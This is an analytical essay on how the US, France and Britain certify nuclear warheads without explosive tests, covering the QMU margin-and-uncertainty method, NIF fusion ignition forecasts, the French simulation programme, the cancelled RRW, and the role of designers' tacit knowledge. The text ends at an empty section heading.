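In 2001 the American laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, to turn such doubts into a yearly judgement on each weapon. By 2006 NNSA had endorsed it as its principal method for assessing and certifying weapons, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Congress then asked the National Academies to review it. The committee worked from classified briefings, and its public report, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins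 and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying* (2009), gives its reasoning without the weapons data.

QMU extends the ordinary engineering practice of leaving a margin of safety. According to the National Academies' *Overview*, the first chapter of the review, the laboratories identify the critical points at which a weapon could fail and estimate two quantities for each. The margin, M, is the distance between the predicted performance and the minimum requirement. The uncertainty, U, is the possible combined error in the prediction and the requirement. The laboratories can be confident if M/U is far above 1, but need to investigate further if it is close to 1 or below it.

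Suppose a cable must hold 100 tonnes, and an engineer calculates that it can hold 120. The margin, M, is 20 tonnes. He thinks his figure for the cable's strength could be off by 5 tonnes and his figure for the load by 3, so the uncertainty, U, is 8 tonnes and M/U is 2.5. If the cable is 5 tonnes weaker than he calculated and the load is 3 tonnes heavier, the cable can still hold 115 tonnes and will carry 103.

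Now suppose the cable has spent thirty years in sea air, and nobody has ever pulled such an old cable until it broke. If the true uncertainty is 25 tonnes, M/U is 20/25, or 0.8, and in the worst case the cable falls 5 tonnes short of the requirement. The predicted strength and the requirement are the same as before, so the change from a comfortable judgement to an alarming one is due entirely to the larger U.

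The engineer could support a figure like 8 by breaking a few dozen new cables. He has no comparable way to arrive at 25, because that requires knowing how much such cables weaken with age. If his calculation leaves out corrosion, he may keep using 8 and reporting a ratio of 2.5.

Even an agreed ratio can mean different things. The National Academies' review, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, reports in its second chapter that the laboratories had no common rule on whether U meant one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, or two. If the errors follow a bell curve and the cable's U of 8 tonnes is one standard deviation, a ratio of 2.5 implies about 1 chance in 160 that the cable will fail. If U is two standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because large errors may be more common than a bell curve allows. But someone told only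 that the ratio is 2.5 can't tell which definition of U the laboratory used.

The committee also distinguished uncertainty due to variation between items from uncertainty due to ignorance, a difference that a single U can obscure. Suppose that one cable in ten leaves the factory with a flaw. Hanging the load from two cables, either of which could hold it alone, raises the chance of success from 90 per cent to 99. Now suppose that every cable is the same, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the engineer is wrong about the strength of the steel. A second cable adds nothing, because if one fails they both will. Ignorance is much worse for a weapons stockpile, because a mistaken belief about a type of warhead could affect every warhead of that type.

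### Why U is hard to know

According to the National Academies, identifying and combining the uncertainties is the most difficult part of the method. The codes left out some physical effects, perhaps including some that nobody had recognised, and represented others only crudely. Their input data were imprecise, and there were few experiments to check the codes against. In 2009 even the best supercomputers were too slow to run the best models in fine enough detail. Faster computers will have eased only that last problem.

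The laboratories' main technique was to repeat a calculation with slightly different inputs. The spread in the results shows how sensitive the real weapon is to those inputs, but only if the code models the physics correctly. The National Academies noted that people often assumed this without saying so. If a simulation of a steel cable leaves out corrosion, an engineer could run it a million times with different strengths of steel and none of the runs would show a rusted cable.

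The old tests help less here than you might expect from their number, because scientists rarely tested a weapon at the point where it would only just work, and so have few measurements of where that point lies. Experiments that produce no nuclear yield cover only a small part of the conditions in an explosion. When a calculation disagreed with an old test, the laboratories could not always tell whether the physics in the calculation was wrong or the computer had solved the equations too coarsely. A senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies committee that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality.

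The committee nevertheless called QMU "sound and valuable", with good reason. The method makes people write down uncertainties they might otherwise leave vague, and it shows which ones matter most, so managers can fund experiments to reduce them. The committee thought the ratio most useful for following one weapon over time. This makes sense because a constant error in U will not hide a decline in M. Designers can also allow for a poorly known U by increasing M. If the engineer buys a cable that should hold 140 tonnes, even an uncertainty of 25 tonnes leaves a ratio of 1.6.

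The committee wrote that "it is not clear how to estimate the accuracy" of a code's prediction for an experiment that nobody has done, no matter how many other experiments the code has matched. It was also unclear how to measure the distance between a new problem and past experience. Scientists had to rely on expert judgement for both.

This makes one of the review's main conclusions hard to apply. The National Academies' *Summary* says that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if its design were sufficiently "close" to tested ones and the QMU method were more mature. It also asks the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness, which nobody yet knew how to measure. That was probably the most honest answer available, but it lets people call a design close because they want to build it.

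### Prediction and outcome at the National Ignition Facility

Unlike weapons designers, fusion scientists at Livermore can still compare a prediction with the real event, a laser shot. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), ignition means that a fuel target releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to it. Codes from the 1990s suggested that NIF could achieve ignition, but this was a long extrapolation. NIF's laser reached 1,850 kilojoules by 2012, about 15 times the 120 kilojoules of Nova, Livermore's previous large laser.

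The first ignition campaign ended in 2012 far short of its goal. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later analysis of one shot from March 2012. The number of neutrons produced is a measure of how much fusion took place, and a simulation of a perfectly symmetrical shot produced about 80 times as many as the real one. When the analysts added the real target's imperfections and uneven compression, the ratio fell to about 2.6 in a two-dimensional simulation and 1.4 in a three-dimensional one.

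Simulation explained most of the shortfall, but only after the experiment had revealed it. The objections that Oreskes and colleagues raised also apply to this explanation, because the analysts knew what answer they were trying to reach. Livermore's scientists could meet those objections by changing the design and firing again, which they did for nearly ten years.

In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70 per cent of the laser energy. The scientists tried to repeat it and found that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences between shots. On 5 December 2022, a shot with a modified design and a more energetic laser achieved ignition, releasing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a team led by Los Alamos had also achieved ignition at NIF by October 2025.

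The codes of the 1990s therefore correctly predicted that a laser of roughly this size could ignite fuel, but they greatly underestimated how difficult it would be. That error matters more for anyone who has to do without the experiment, because it took failed shots to reveal the effects missing from the codes. The comparison is unfair to weapons codes in one respect, because weapons designers have a large record of successful tests close to the weapons they now look after, whereas nobody had ever achieved laser ignition when NIF's designers made their predictions.

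### Forecasting a shot with machine learning

By late 2022 Livermore had a better way to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. A team combined many simulations with the results of past shots. They trained neural networks to imitate the simulation code, so they could try far more possibilities than with the code alone. They used the attempts to repeat the 2021 shot to estimate how much real shots of the same design varied, then applied that variation to the new design to calculate the range of likely results.

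Several shots of nearly the same design had shown the team how much the results could vary, which is part of the uncertainty (the U in QMU). Simulations alone could not have supplied this information, however many the team ran. Machine learning let the team use it quickly enough to forecast the next shot.

Published accounts give different figures for the forecast probability of ignition. The journal article *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts it at greater than 70 per cent. Earlier figures were lower. Eight days after the shot, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said that the pre-shot predictions had given a better than 50 per cent chance, as FedScoop reported in *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. Livermore's own account gives 50.2 per cent,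 against 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 per cent and 7 per cent for the same two designs.

The differences may come from different versions of the model, or from using it to answer slightly different questions. A forecast should be judged by the number people had before the event. LLNL says the team showed its graphs to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, when the modelled chance of ignition was "essentially a coin flip". So 50 per cent is the safer figure.

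A single success hardly distinguishes a 70 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance, since it is only 1.4 times as likely under the first. Even if forecasts of 70 per cent were exactly right, it would take about 36 shots on average to favour them over 50 per cent by odds of 20 to 1. (Each shot adds an average of about 0.08 to the natural logarithm of the odds, and odds of 20 to 1 require 3.0.) NIF fires about ten full-scale fusion shots a year, so that would take more than three years.

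The forecast of the energy released is stronger evidence, because it could have been wrong in more ways. The team expected two to three times the 2021 yield, or roughly 2.7 to 4.1 megajoules, and the measured yield, 3.15 megajoules, was within that range. Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and hoped to repeat the exercise through 2023. By November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues reported that later shots with the more powerful laser had confirmed the predictions.

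Those later shots are better evidence about the model than the famous one, because each tested the model again and the team could use the result to correct its next forecast. But they are most informative about designs similar to those the team had already fired. For a very different target, the forecasters would again have to guess how much of what they had learned applied.

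## Have new warheads been designed without testing them?

Since it stopped testing in 1996, France has put two new nuclear warheads into service without exploding either of them. It had prepared by using its last tests to try out the kind of design it would later depend on. The United States began work on a comparable warhead in 2004 and cancelled it five years later, before its scientists had determined whether they could certify it.

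A simple nuclear weapon can be built without tests or supercomputers, so an untested weapon is not by itself evidence of what simulation can do. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 was of an untested type, designed decades before supercomputers. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, another chapter of the 2009 review, says its designers estimated its power to within a factor of two. They could accept that error because the design was simple, but it would be far too large today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* argues that a country content with about a dozen big, clumsy bombs would never need to test again. A modern missile warhead has to meet much stricter requirements, so designing one without testing would be stronger evidence for simulation, though how strong depends on how far the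 design departs from ones that have been exploded.

### Four degrees of novelty

*Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, describes NNSA's three categories of work on warheads. In refurbishment, engineers replace ageing parts with nearly identical ones. In reuse, they use surplus nuclear components from other types of warhead. In replacement, they replace some or all of the weapon's components with modern designs. Deliberate changes that keep most of a weapon's tested design do not fit easily into these categories, so the table lists them separately.

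| Degree of novelty | Has anyone done it without a new full test? |
|---|---|
| Maintaining a tested design | Yes, many times |
| Modifying a tested design | Yes, for example the American B61-13 bomb |
| Combining components tested in different weapons | Studied in the United States, where JASON thought it too early to judge in 2015 |
| Fielding a design never tested as a whole | Yes, in France, after tests of the design principle |

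Even maintenance involves some novelty. In 2007 NNSA certified a rebuilt plutonium core for the W88, a submarine missile warhead. The work had taken more than a decade even though the core was a copy of one that had gone through nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility*. Livermore, which was arguing for more tests at the time, had warned in 1987 that exact copies were impossible because suppliers go out of business, batches of material differ, and the laboratory had "never known enough about every detail to specify everything that may be important". But in a 1978 letter to President Carter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, three weapons scientists had argued that the country could copy its weapons faithfully if it took enough trouble, for instance by stockpiling commercial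 materials that might disappear from the market.

Combining components from different weapons is harder to assess, because each may have worked in its original weapon but never been tested with the others. Around 2014 the US government planned a set of warheads that could each be used on both land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Some might have reused nuclear components from retired weapons. JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015) found that the uncertainties for one such combination might be larger than for existing warheads, partly because far fewer old tests were relevant. It called the laboratories' early studies encouraging but said it was too early to tell whether anyone could certify the resulting warhead.

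A warhead's novelty is only a rough guide to how hard it is to certify. In 2009 JASON concluded that the difficulty depends on the details of the design, its margins and its uncertainties, and not just on its category. A small change to a weapon with little margin may be riskier than a new design with a large one. Both the French and the American projects relied on that idea.

### France's last tests and its first simulated warheads

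The CEA began considering replacing tests with laboratory experiments in 1989. In 1991, with the defence ministry's agreement, it started a programme to prepare for a limit on testing. The moratorium of April 1992 still surprised the CEA. According to a CEA history, President Mitterrand imposed it on the weapons scientists and the armed forces without real consultation.

Roger Baléras, who ran the CEA's weapons division, objected that his staff needed a few more tests before they could rely on simulation. He wanted to try out what the CEA calls "robust" charges, which are nuclear devices hardly affected by small variations in manufacture or by the physical effects that the models of the time represented poorly. Similarly, an engineer who cannot calculate how fast a steel cable will corrode can use a cable that does not rust, so that her error matters less. Baléras also wanted some heavily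 instrumented physics experiments. The CEA had noted the trouble the United States had in certifying new warheads after the 1958–1961 testing moratorium.

In July 1993 Mitterrand appointed a commission under Admiral Jacques Lanxade, the chief of the defence staff, which concluded that France should resume testing. President Chirac did so two years later. Of the six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996, five served to validate the move to simulation. The other was to certify the TN 75, an extremely optimised submarine warhead that the CEA had been designing since 1985. Its successors would have to do without a test.

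In May 1994, Mitterrand had asked for a complete simulation that would let France develop, without new tests, the weapons it would need by about 2010. The CEA responded by developing what it calls a guarantee standard, a chain of simulation codes together with their input data and rules for their use. It produced three generations of these between 1996 and 2016, each more precise than the last, and used them to design and certify two warheads. The TNA, for an air-launched missile, entered service in 2009. The TNO, for submarine missiles, followed in 2016.

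The CEA puts public investment in the programme at about €7 billion over twenty years, or €350 million a year. The French defence ministry estimates that guaranteeing the weapons by simulation costs 60 per cent less than guaranteeing them did in the testing years, whereas American planners expected no saving. The two countries may be counting different things. The American budget covered the care of a much larger and more varied stockpile, and France also closed and dismantled its Pacific test site.

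France certified the first warhead, the TNA, in 2009, before the programme's Laser Mégajoule was in use. The CEA calls this laser indispensable for validating its models of the nuclear phase of an explosion, but it did not begin experiments until October 2014 and first achieved fusion in 2019. A smaller prototype had been running since 2002. An X-ray facility that opened at the end of 1999 supplied all the experiments both warheads needed on the phase before the nuclear reactions start. When the TNA was certified, the CEA's fastest computer for weapons work was TERA 10, at 50 or 60 trillion calculations a second (its two histories differ), little more than half the speed the American laboratories had set as their goal and reached in 2005.

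So the CEA certified its first simulation-based warhead with a modest computer and without its most famous instrument. For the nuclear phase, it must have relied heavily on the records of old tests and on the robustness of the design. CEA's *Defence and security*, from its annual report for 2020, states that past test results underpin the guarantee that simulation provides.

### What "without testing" means in France

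France designed the TNA and the TNO without ever exploding either, but it had tested the principle behind them in explosions it carried out partly for that purpose. The CEA says it validated a principle and not a particular device, so it is unclear how closely either warhead resembles anything that exploded in the Pacific. A close resemblance would make the warheads more like careful modifications of tested devices, while a loose one would mean that France relied much more on its codes. Either way, the example is little evidence that a country could design an advanced warhead with codes but no tests of its own to check them against.

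France has still tested the rest of the weapon. In 2012 the French air force fired its new missile with a mock-up of the TNA warhead on board, and the navy has continued to test-fire its submarine missiles.

France also kept a tested warhead alongside one of the new ones. The CEA certified extensions to the TN 75's working life in 2012, 2018 and 2021, so for some years the submarine force could draw on both the TN 75 and the TNO. This overlap may simply have resulted from the replacement schedule, but it was also a sensible precaution. JASON found that a second type of warhead can be worth having even if experts judge it less reliable than the first, because the two are unlikely to share an undiscovered flaw. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a hidden flaw has ruined every warhead of the tested type, and a 10 per cent chance for the untested type, a force with only the tested type has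 a 5 per cent chance of having no working warheads. With both types, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10), provided that the flaws are unrelated. If the flaw is in a component or design principle that both types use, the second type gives no protection. The French air force had both types only briefly, because it retired its last older warhead after the CEA finished delivering the TNA in 2011.

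Almost everything the public knows about the two warheads comes from the organisation that designed them. The CEA writes that only its weapons director can guarantee to the president that they will work. The United States has rival laboratories, and its Congress sends warhead plans to outside scientists for review. France may well have had equally searching reviews in secret. Its public record describes only successes, but an official history would probably do so even if some people had doubts.

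### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The American project, the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW), was a reaction to how the country had designed its Cold War weapons. Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, said that to meet demanding military requirements, "we designed these systems very close to performance cliffs", meaning points at which they would fail. NNSA feared that every replacement part took an old warhead a little further from the version that had passed its tests. It launched the RRW in 2004, planning to give up some Cold War performance in exchange for wider margins. The new weapon was also supposed to be easier to make and maintain, less likely to go off by accident, and harder for a thief to set off.

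NNSA was therefore arguing that an untested new warhead would be easier to certify than a tested old one. Its reasoning was the same as France's, that a wide margin can make up for a poor prediction. Critics replied that the laboratories could maintain the existing warheads indefinitely, and that a stockpile of untested designs might one day create pressure to test them. The evidence favored the critics on the existing warheads. The laboratories had already found that plutonium aged slowly, and in 2009 JASON found no evidence that the accumulated changes had made certification riskier. It thought the warheads could last for decades more with the methods already in use. These findings made the RRW much less urgent, though they did not show that the new design would fail.

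In March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design for the RRW over one from Los Alamos. According to the National Academies, Livermore began with tested designs and then altered them to widen the margins. The physicist David Hafemeister wrote at the time that Livermore's design was the more cautious of the two and had already been tested, while the Los Alamos design was more creative and untested. This overstates how settled the matter was, because the RRW was somewhere between a modified weapon and a new one, and it was hard to decide how much the alterations mattered.

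Congress asked JASON whether anyone could certify such a warhead without a nuclear test. In a summary dated 29 August 2007, JASON answered that "certification is not yet assured" and that the plan for achieving it needed more development. It said nobody could yet quantify how well the codes predicted departures from a tested design. It wanted more work on how the warhead might fail, on the new safety and security features, and on the effects of new manufacturing processes. It also wanted a larger role for outside reviewers. *JASON Questions RRW* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a further recommendation that future codes should be able to predict a device's performance, its failure, and the limits of the codes' own validity.

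The National Academies later suggested that one way to do this was to design an experiment that should fail and check whether it failed as predicted. Reproducing only successful experiments does not show that a code can predict where failure begins. They also thought the experiments planned for the RRW were minimal. The schedule assumed that these would succeed and left too little time to explain unexpected results.

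NNSA announced the JASON report under the headline *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). Thomas D'Agostino, who by then headed the agency, said he was pleased that JASON "feels that we are on the right track". Further down, the press release qualified this, saying that the agency's approach could determine that the warhead was certifiable without a test "with additional technical, experimental and peer review enhancements". Lewis mocked the qualification, saying that the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937, would also have been fine with such enhancements.

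The two readings differ more in emphasis than in facts. JASON thought the laboratories might be able to certify the warhead. But NNSA presented JASON's list of missing evidence as if it were an endorsement, and its later conduct supports the critics. The arms control blog Nukes of Hazard (2008) pointed out that by early 2008 NNSA was citing the JASON review in a budget request as a source of scientific problems it needed money to solve.

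FAS asked how much confidence would be enough, a question neither side had answered. It guessed that the JASON scientists, if asked, would all have expressed high confidence that the new warhead would work. But if they meant 90 per cent, and confidence in the existing warheads was already 98 or 99, the replacement would have made the stockpile less dependable. The percentages are illustrative, but a new warhead does have to be better than the one it replaces, and that is a high standard for a country with a large stock of tested weapons.

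Politicians stopped the RRW before scientists could settle whether it could be certified without testing. In June 2007, two months before the date on JASON's summary, the House of Representatives voted to remove all of the roughly $89 million that NNSA had requested for the next year. The House said the country should first reassess its nuclear strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*. Congress gave NNSA nothing for the RRW in 2008 or 2009, and the administration cancelled it in its budget for 2010. NNSA had received about $70 million for it over three years, far too little to show what the laboratories could have done. The RRW is therefore weak evidence that simulation could not have certified a new American warhead, and better evidence of how much work remained in 2007, after more than a decade of stewardship.

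### Warheads in development in 2026

The United States is now developing several weapons, some far more novel than others. The least novel is the B61-13, an air-dropped bomb based directly on the earlier B61-12 but with a higher yield. The military has begun to field it, and in September 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that its Y-12 factory in Tennessee had finished one of the bomb's main assemblies seven months ahead of schedule.

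The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is a larger step. Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) reports the Navy's statement of 24 September that the programme had entered engineering and manufacturing development, in which engineers complete the production design and prove that factories can make it. The Navy calls it the first American programme of its kind in nearly four decades, which does not count the RRW. In the same statement, Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, called the W93 a "critical new weapon", but neither he nor the Navy said how the laboratories would certify it or whether that would involve a nuclear test. Williams has advised against explosive testing, but the president's order of October 2025 still stands, so certification without a test is the working expectation for the W93 but not a public commitment.

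Britain's position is clearer, because it has ratified the test-ban treaty. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment has been developing a warhead called Astraea since 2020, according to *UK ratchets up nuclear spending* (Höller, 2026). The Ministry of Defence confirmed in October 2025 that the project was progressing (West, 2025, *UK confirms new Astraea nuclear warhead progressing*). By August 2026 the ministry had, by its own figures, committed £15 billion over the current Parliament to the wider warhead programme (Defence Industry Europe, 2026, *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme*). Astraea passed a system design review in August 2025, according to *英國逾30年首款核彈頭Astraea亮相 與美國W93/Mk7計畫同步* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the trade press. British specialists then carried out a trial without a nuclear explosion at Los Alamos in September, and another followed in December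 at EPURE, the X-ray facility in Burgundy that Britain shares with France.

If Astraea enters service, Britain will become the second country to field a new warhead without a new test, but it will not have repeated the French result independently. Britain calls the design its own, but is developing it in parallel with the American W93 under a 1958 agreement that lets Britain and the United States exchange nuclear materials, technology and expertise. Some of the experiments also take place in France, and the three programmes have enough in common that a mistaken assumption could spread from one to another.

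Outsiders cannot tell how much the newest American weapon borrows from existing bombs. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed $77 million for the B94, the first new designation for a nuclear bomb in decades. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, thinks it is probably a weapon for attacking deeply buried targets that NNSA already had in development. Earlier in the year, an NNSA spokesperson had said that more information about the weapon in development would appear "when it is strategically beneficial to the United States".

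France is preparing to design another warhead without testing it. The CEA expects a warhead to need renewal after about twenty years, which for the TNA would be around 2029, and it has begun a new phase of its simulation programme that runs to 2035. In June 2020 the navy fired a submarine missile carrying instruments to help the CEA check its options for the next sea-based warhead. The TNA's designers began work soon after the last nuclear tests, using a principle that those tests had just confirmed. Their successors will have faster computers and a working laser, but they will also have to overcome a new generation of adversary defences, and each change they make to do so could take the design further from the tests of 1995 and 1996.

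## Does simulation remove the need for experienced people?

Simulation has not removed the need for experienced people, because somebody still has to judge when to trust the code's results. Replacing tests with simulation has made these people harder to train, since new designers can't learn from test explosions as earlier designers did. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if nobody designed weapons for long enough, the knowledge of how to build them could partly disappear.

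### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement learned by practice and hard to put in writing. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work. Most people can ride one, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to do it by giving them a list of instructions.

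A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) sets out the full case. Written knowledge survives as long as somebody keeps a copy, but tacit knowledge passes from person to person and can die out if the people who have it retire without successors. Anyone who wanted it back would have to learn by trial and error, as the first people did, and might find it just as hard. If nuclear weapons depend on such knowledge, then after a gap of perhaps two generations a state with all the old drawings would still have to reinvent much of the weapon.

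MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge is that the original physicists badly underestimated the task. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the fissile material. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had not foreseen. But MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the physicists may have underestimated the task because they lacked written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

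### What designers said about their codes

Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers among them said that even the best codes left out important physics. One estimated that the codes explained at best 95 per cent of physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50. Another said that a code could give the right answer without anybody knowing why. Designers therefore used their own judgement to decide which parts of a code to trust. One had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

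Much of this judgement was about small things, such as whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Factories asked the laboratory because thoroughly testing every such part would have cost too much. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon.

A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to complete the training. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country ranged from about 50 to 70. Younger designers took their results to older ones for review and competed hard for a place in the test schedule. One designer said that perhaps one proposal in twenty made it onto the schedule, and he had seen men cry over how colleagues received their ideas.

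MacKenzie and Spinardi report that even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban thought judgement was essential, as did the computing specialists, who had more reason to defend the codes. This is a good answer to the objection that staff had a motive to say computers could not replace them, since the laboratories were fighting a ban at the time. A stronger objection is that nearly all the staff had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Judgement presumably matters less for a cruder design.

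The interviews also describe what happened when testing stopped during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Designers relied on their codes more and believed them more. Some senior staff left, and one interviewee said of the codes that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. Designers told the sociologists that they now understood that problem well. Still, confidence in the codes had grown during the moratorium without any new evidence to justify it, though this is a single case from a time of primitive computers.

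### What the spread of weapons shows

If written instructions were enough, countries that started later should have moved faster. The table uses dates from MacKenzie's chapter, some of which are approximate.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Had worked with an earlier design team? | Began by copying a design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
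| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

None of them beat the Americans, although all of them knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union even had a detailed description of the American design from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had to explain why he wanted as many as 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number.

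Tacit knowledge explains the order of the countries less well. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory when they got home. If personal experience were the main constraint, Britain should have followed fastest. But it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, and as long as France, which had no design to copy and no designers from an earlier programme. Stalin gave his project the highest priority, while other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on producing nuclear material. Money and organisation explain the difference better, though five countries are too few to settle the matter.

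MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that their evidence cannot separate the two explanations. Every country in the table had to produce its nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

Livermore's early years distinguish better between these explanations. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and to the national supply of nuclear material. Its first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the supporting tower standing, and it had no success until March 1955. A lack of material cannot explain these failures. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so some of them resulted from trying something new.

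Pakistan may be the strongest case for the importance of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a weapon design and, in 1982, enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan still spent several years learning to make the design work. An American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". If the reports are accurate, Pakistan had a proven design and the material for a first weapon, and the most obvious thing it still lacked was skill.

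Iraq is an example of the limits of replacing skill with purchased equipment. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its weapons programme had plenty of money and had bought specialised machines from several Western countries, along with relevant computer programs, but it had not produced a weapon. A shortage of skilled staff was one of its main weaknesses. Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, and foreign governments had intercepted some of its purchases.

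Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. This fits the evidence well, since newcomers have had to build up their own skill, and most did so without much personal contact with earlier programmes.

### How much could the world forget?

"Uninvention" is too strong a word for what might follow from this, and MacKenzie and Spinardi limit their own claim. Everyone would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, which was in doubt before 1945. The civilian nuclear industry and other branches of engineering would preserve some of the relevant skills. A state or group willing to accept a crude device might also avoid much of the work that earlier programmes did.

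The American government once tested whether people without weapons experience could design a bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore gave three young physicists only unclassified information and asked them to produce a credible design, which they did. But they didn't have to build the bomb, and the tacit knowledge in dispute is mostly about building one and knowing whether it will work. South Africa did build weapons with a fairly small, secret programme that took some short cuts, although MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence still followed it in reasonable detail.

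The world could plausibly lose the ability to make refined weapons quickly and with confidence. This loss would matter to a country that disarmed but hoped to deter others by its ability to rearm. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who warned that "it can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence" what one once knew how to do. The loss would also help inspectors, since a state that has to learn by trial and error gives them more time to notice what it is doing.

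Later writers have treated skill as one part of a larger process. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a system of materials, abilities, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. This improves on the original idea, because the history of the spread of nuclear weapons suggests that a state with the money, materials and will can eventually recover the skill.

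### Have the laboratories forgotten?

MacKenzie and Spinardi also raised the possibility of an accidental uninvention, in which a country kept its weapons but lost the people who understood them. Weapons scientists shared the worry. In a 1993 discussion among 22 leading current and retired Los Alamos staff, one said there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. The speaker thought the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons if the laboratories could not test them.

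But the knowledge is spread across people in many specialities, not just a few dozen designers, and coordinating them is itself a tacit skill. As old skills fade, people may also develop new ones by doing new work.

The British experience shows how widely the knowledge is spread. The British scientists who had been at Los Alamos had worked in several of its divisions, but between them they had no direct experience of some parts of the work, and Britain had to build an organisation of thousands to fill the gaps. Because the knowledge is spread across so many people, no single retirement can destroy it. For the same reason, a laboratory could keep good people in every speciality and still lose the ability to combine their work if it went too long without a project that needed all of them.

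It is harder to tell whether new skills have made up for the old ones, but two anthropologists have described how the laboratories changed. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper by an anthropologist who spent six years observing Los Alamos, reports that staff joked about being dinosaurs. A senior engineer whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests asked her, "how do you save a dying culture?" He doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test if ordered to. Yet almost fourteen years after the last test explosion, she found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent. She attributes this to the community keeping its identity and its belief in its mission while its methods changed.

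Her observations are good evidence that the institution survived. They are much weaker evidence that its members could still tell a sound weapon from a faulty one, because MacKenzie and Spinardi feared precisely that people would stay confident after losing their skill.

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began his fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* that the laboratory used nuclear tests to train young designers and to decide whose judgement counted. Under stockpile stewardship, Livermore found new ways to do both. Designers later told him they were very confident in the weapons, because the results of experiments and codes were consistent and the designers largely agreed with one another.

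That agreement would be more reassuring if the designers had learned in different ways, because people who train on the same codes and experiments may share the same mistakes. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that novices who rely on a code are like drunk drivers who think they are driving well. The moratorium of 1958 suggests that he had a point, although older experts often say such things about their successors.

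Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore physicist who supported a test ban, wanted the laboratories to rely less on new judgement. He proposed replacing old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, much as Russia later did. The American programme instead allows changes during refurbishment, so designers have to judge whether each one matters. Kidder's approach would require fewer of these judgements, but still some, because even careful copies are never quite exact.

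### Training designers without explosions

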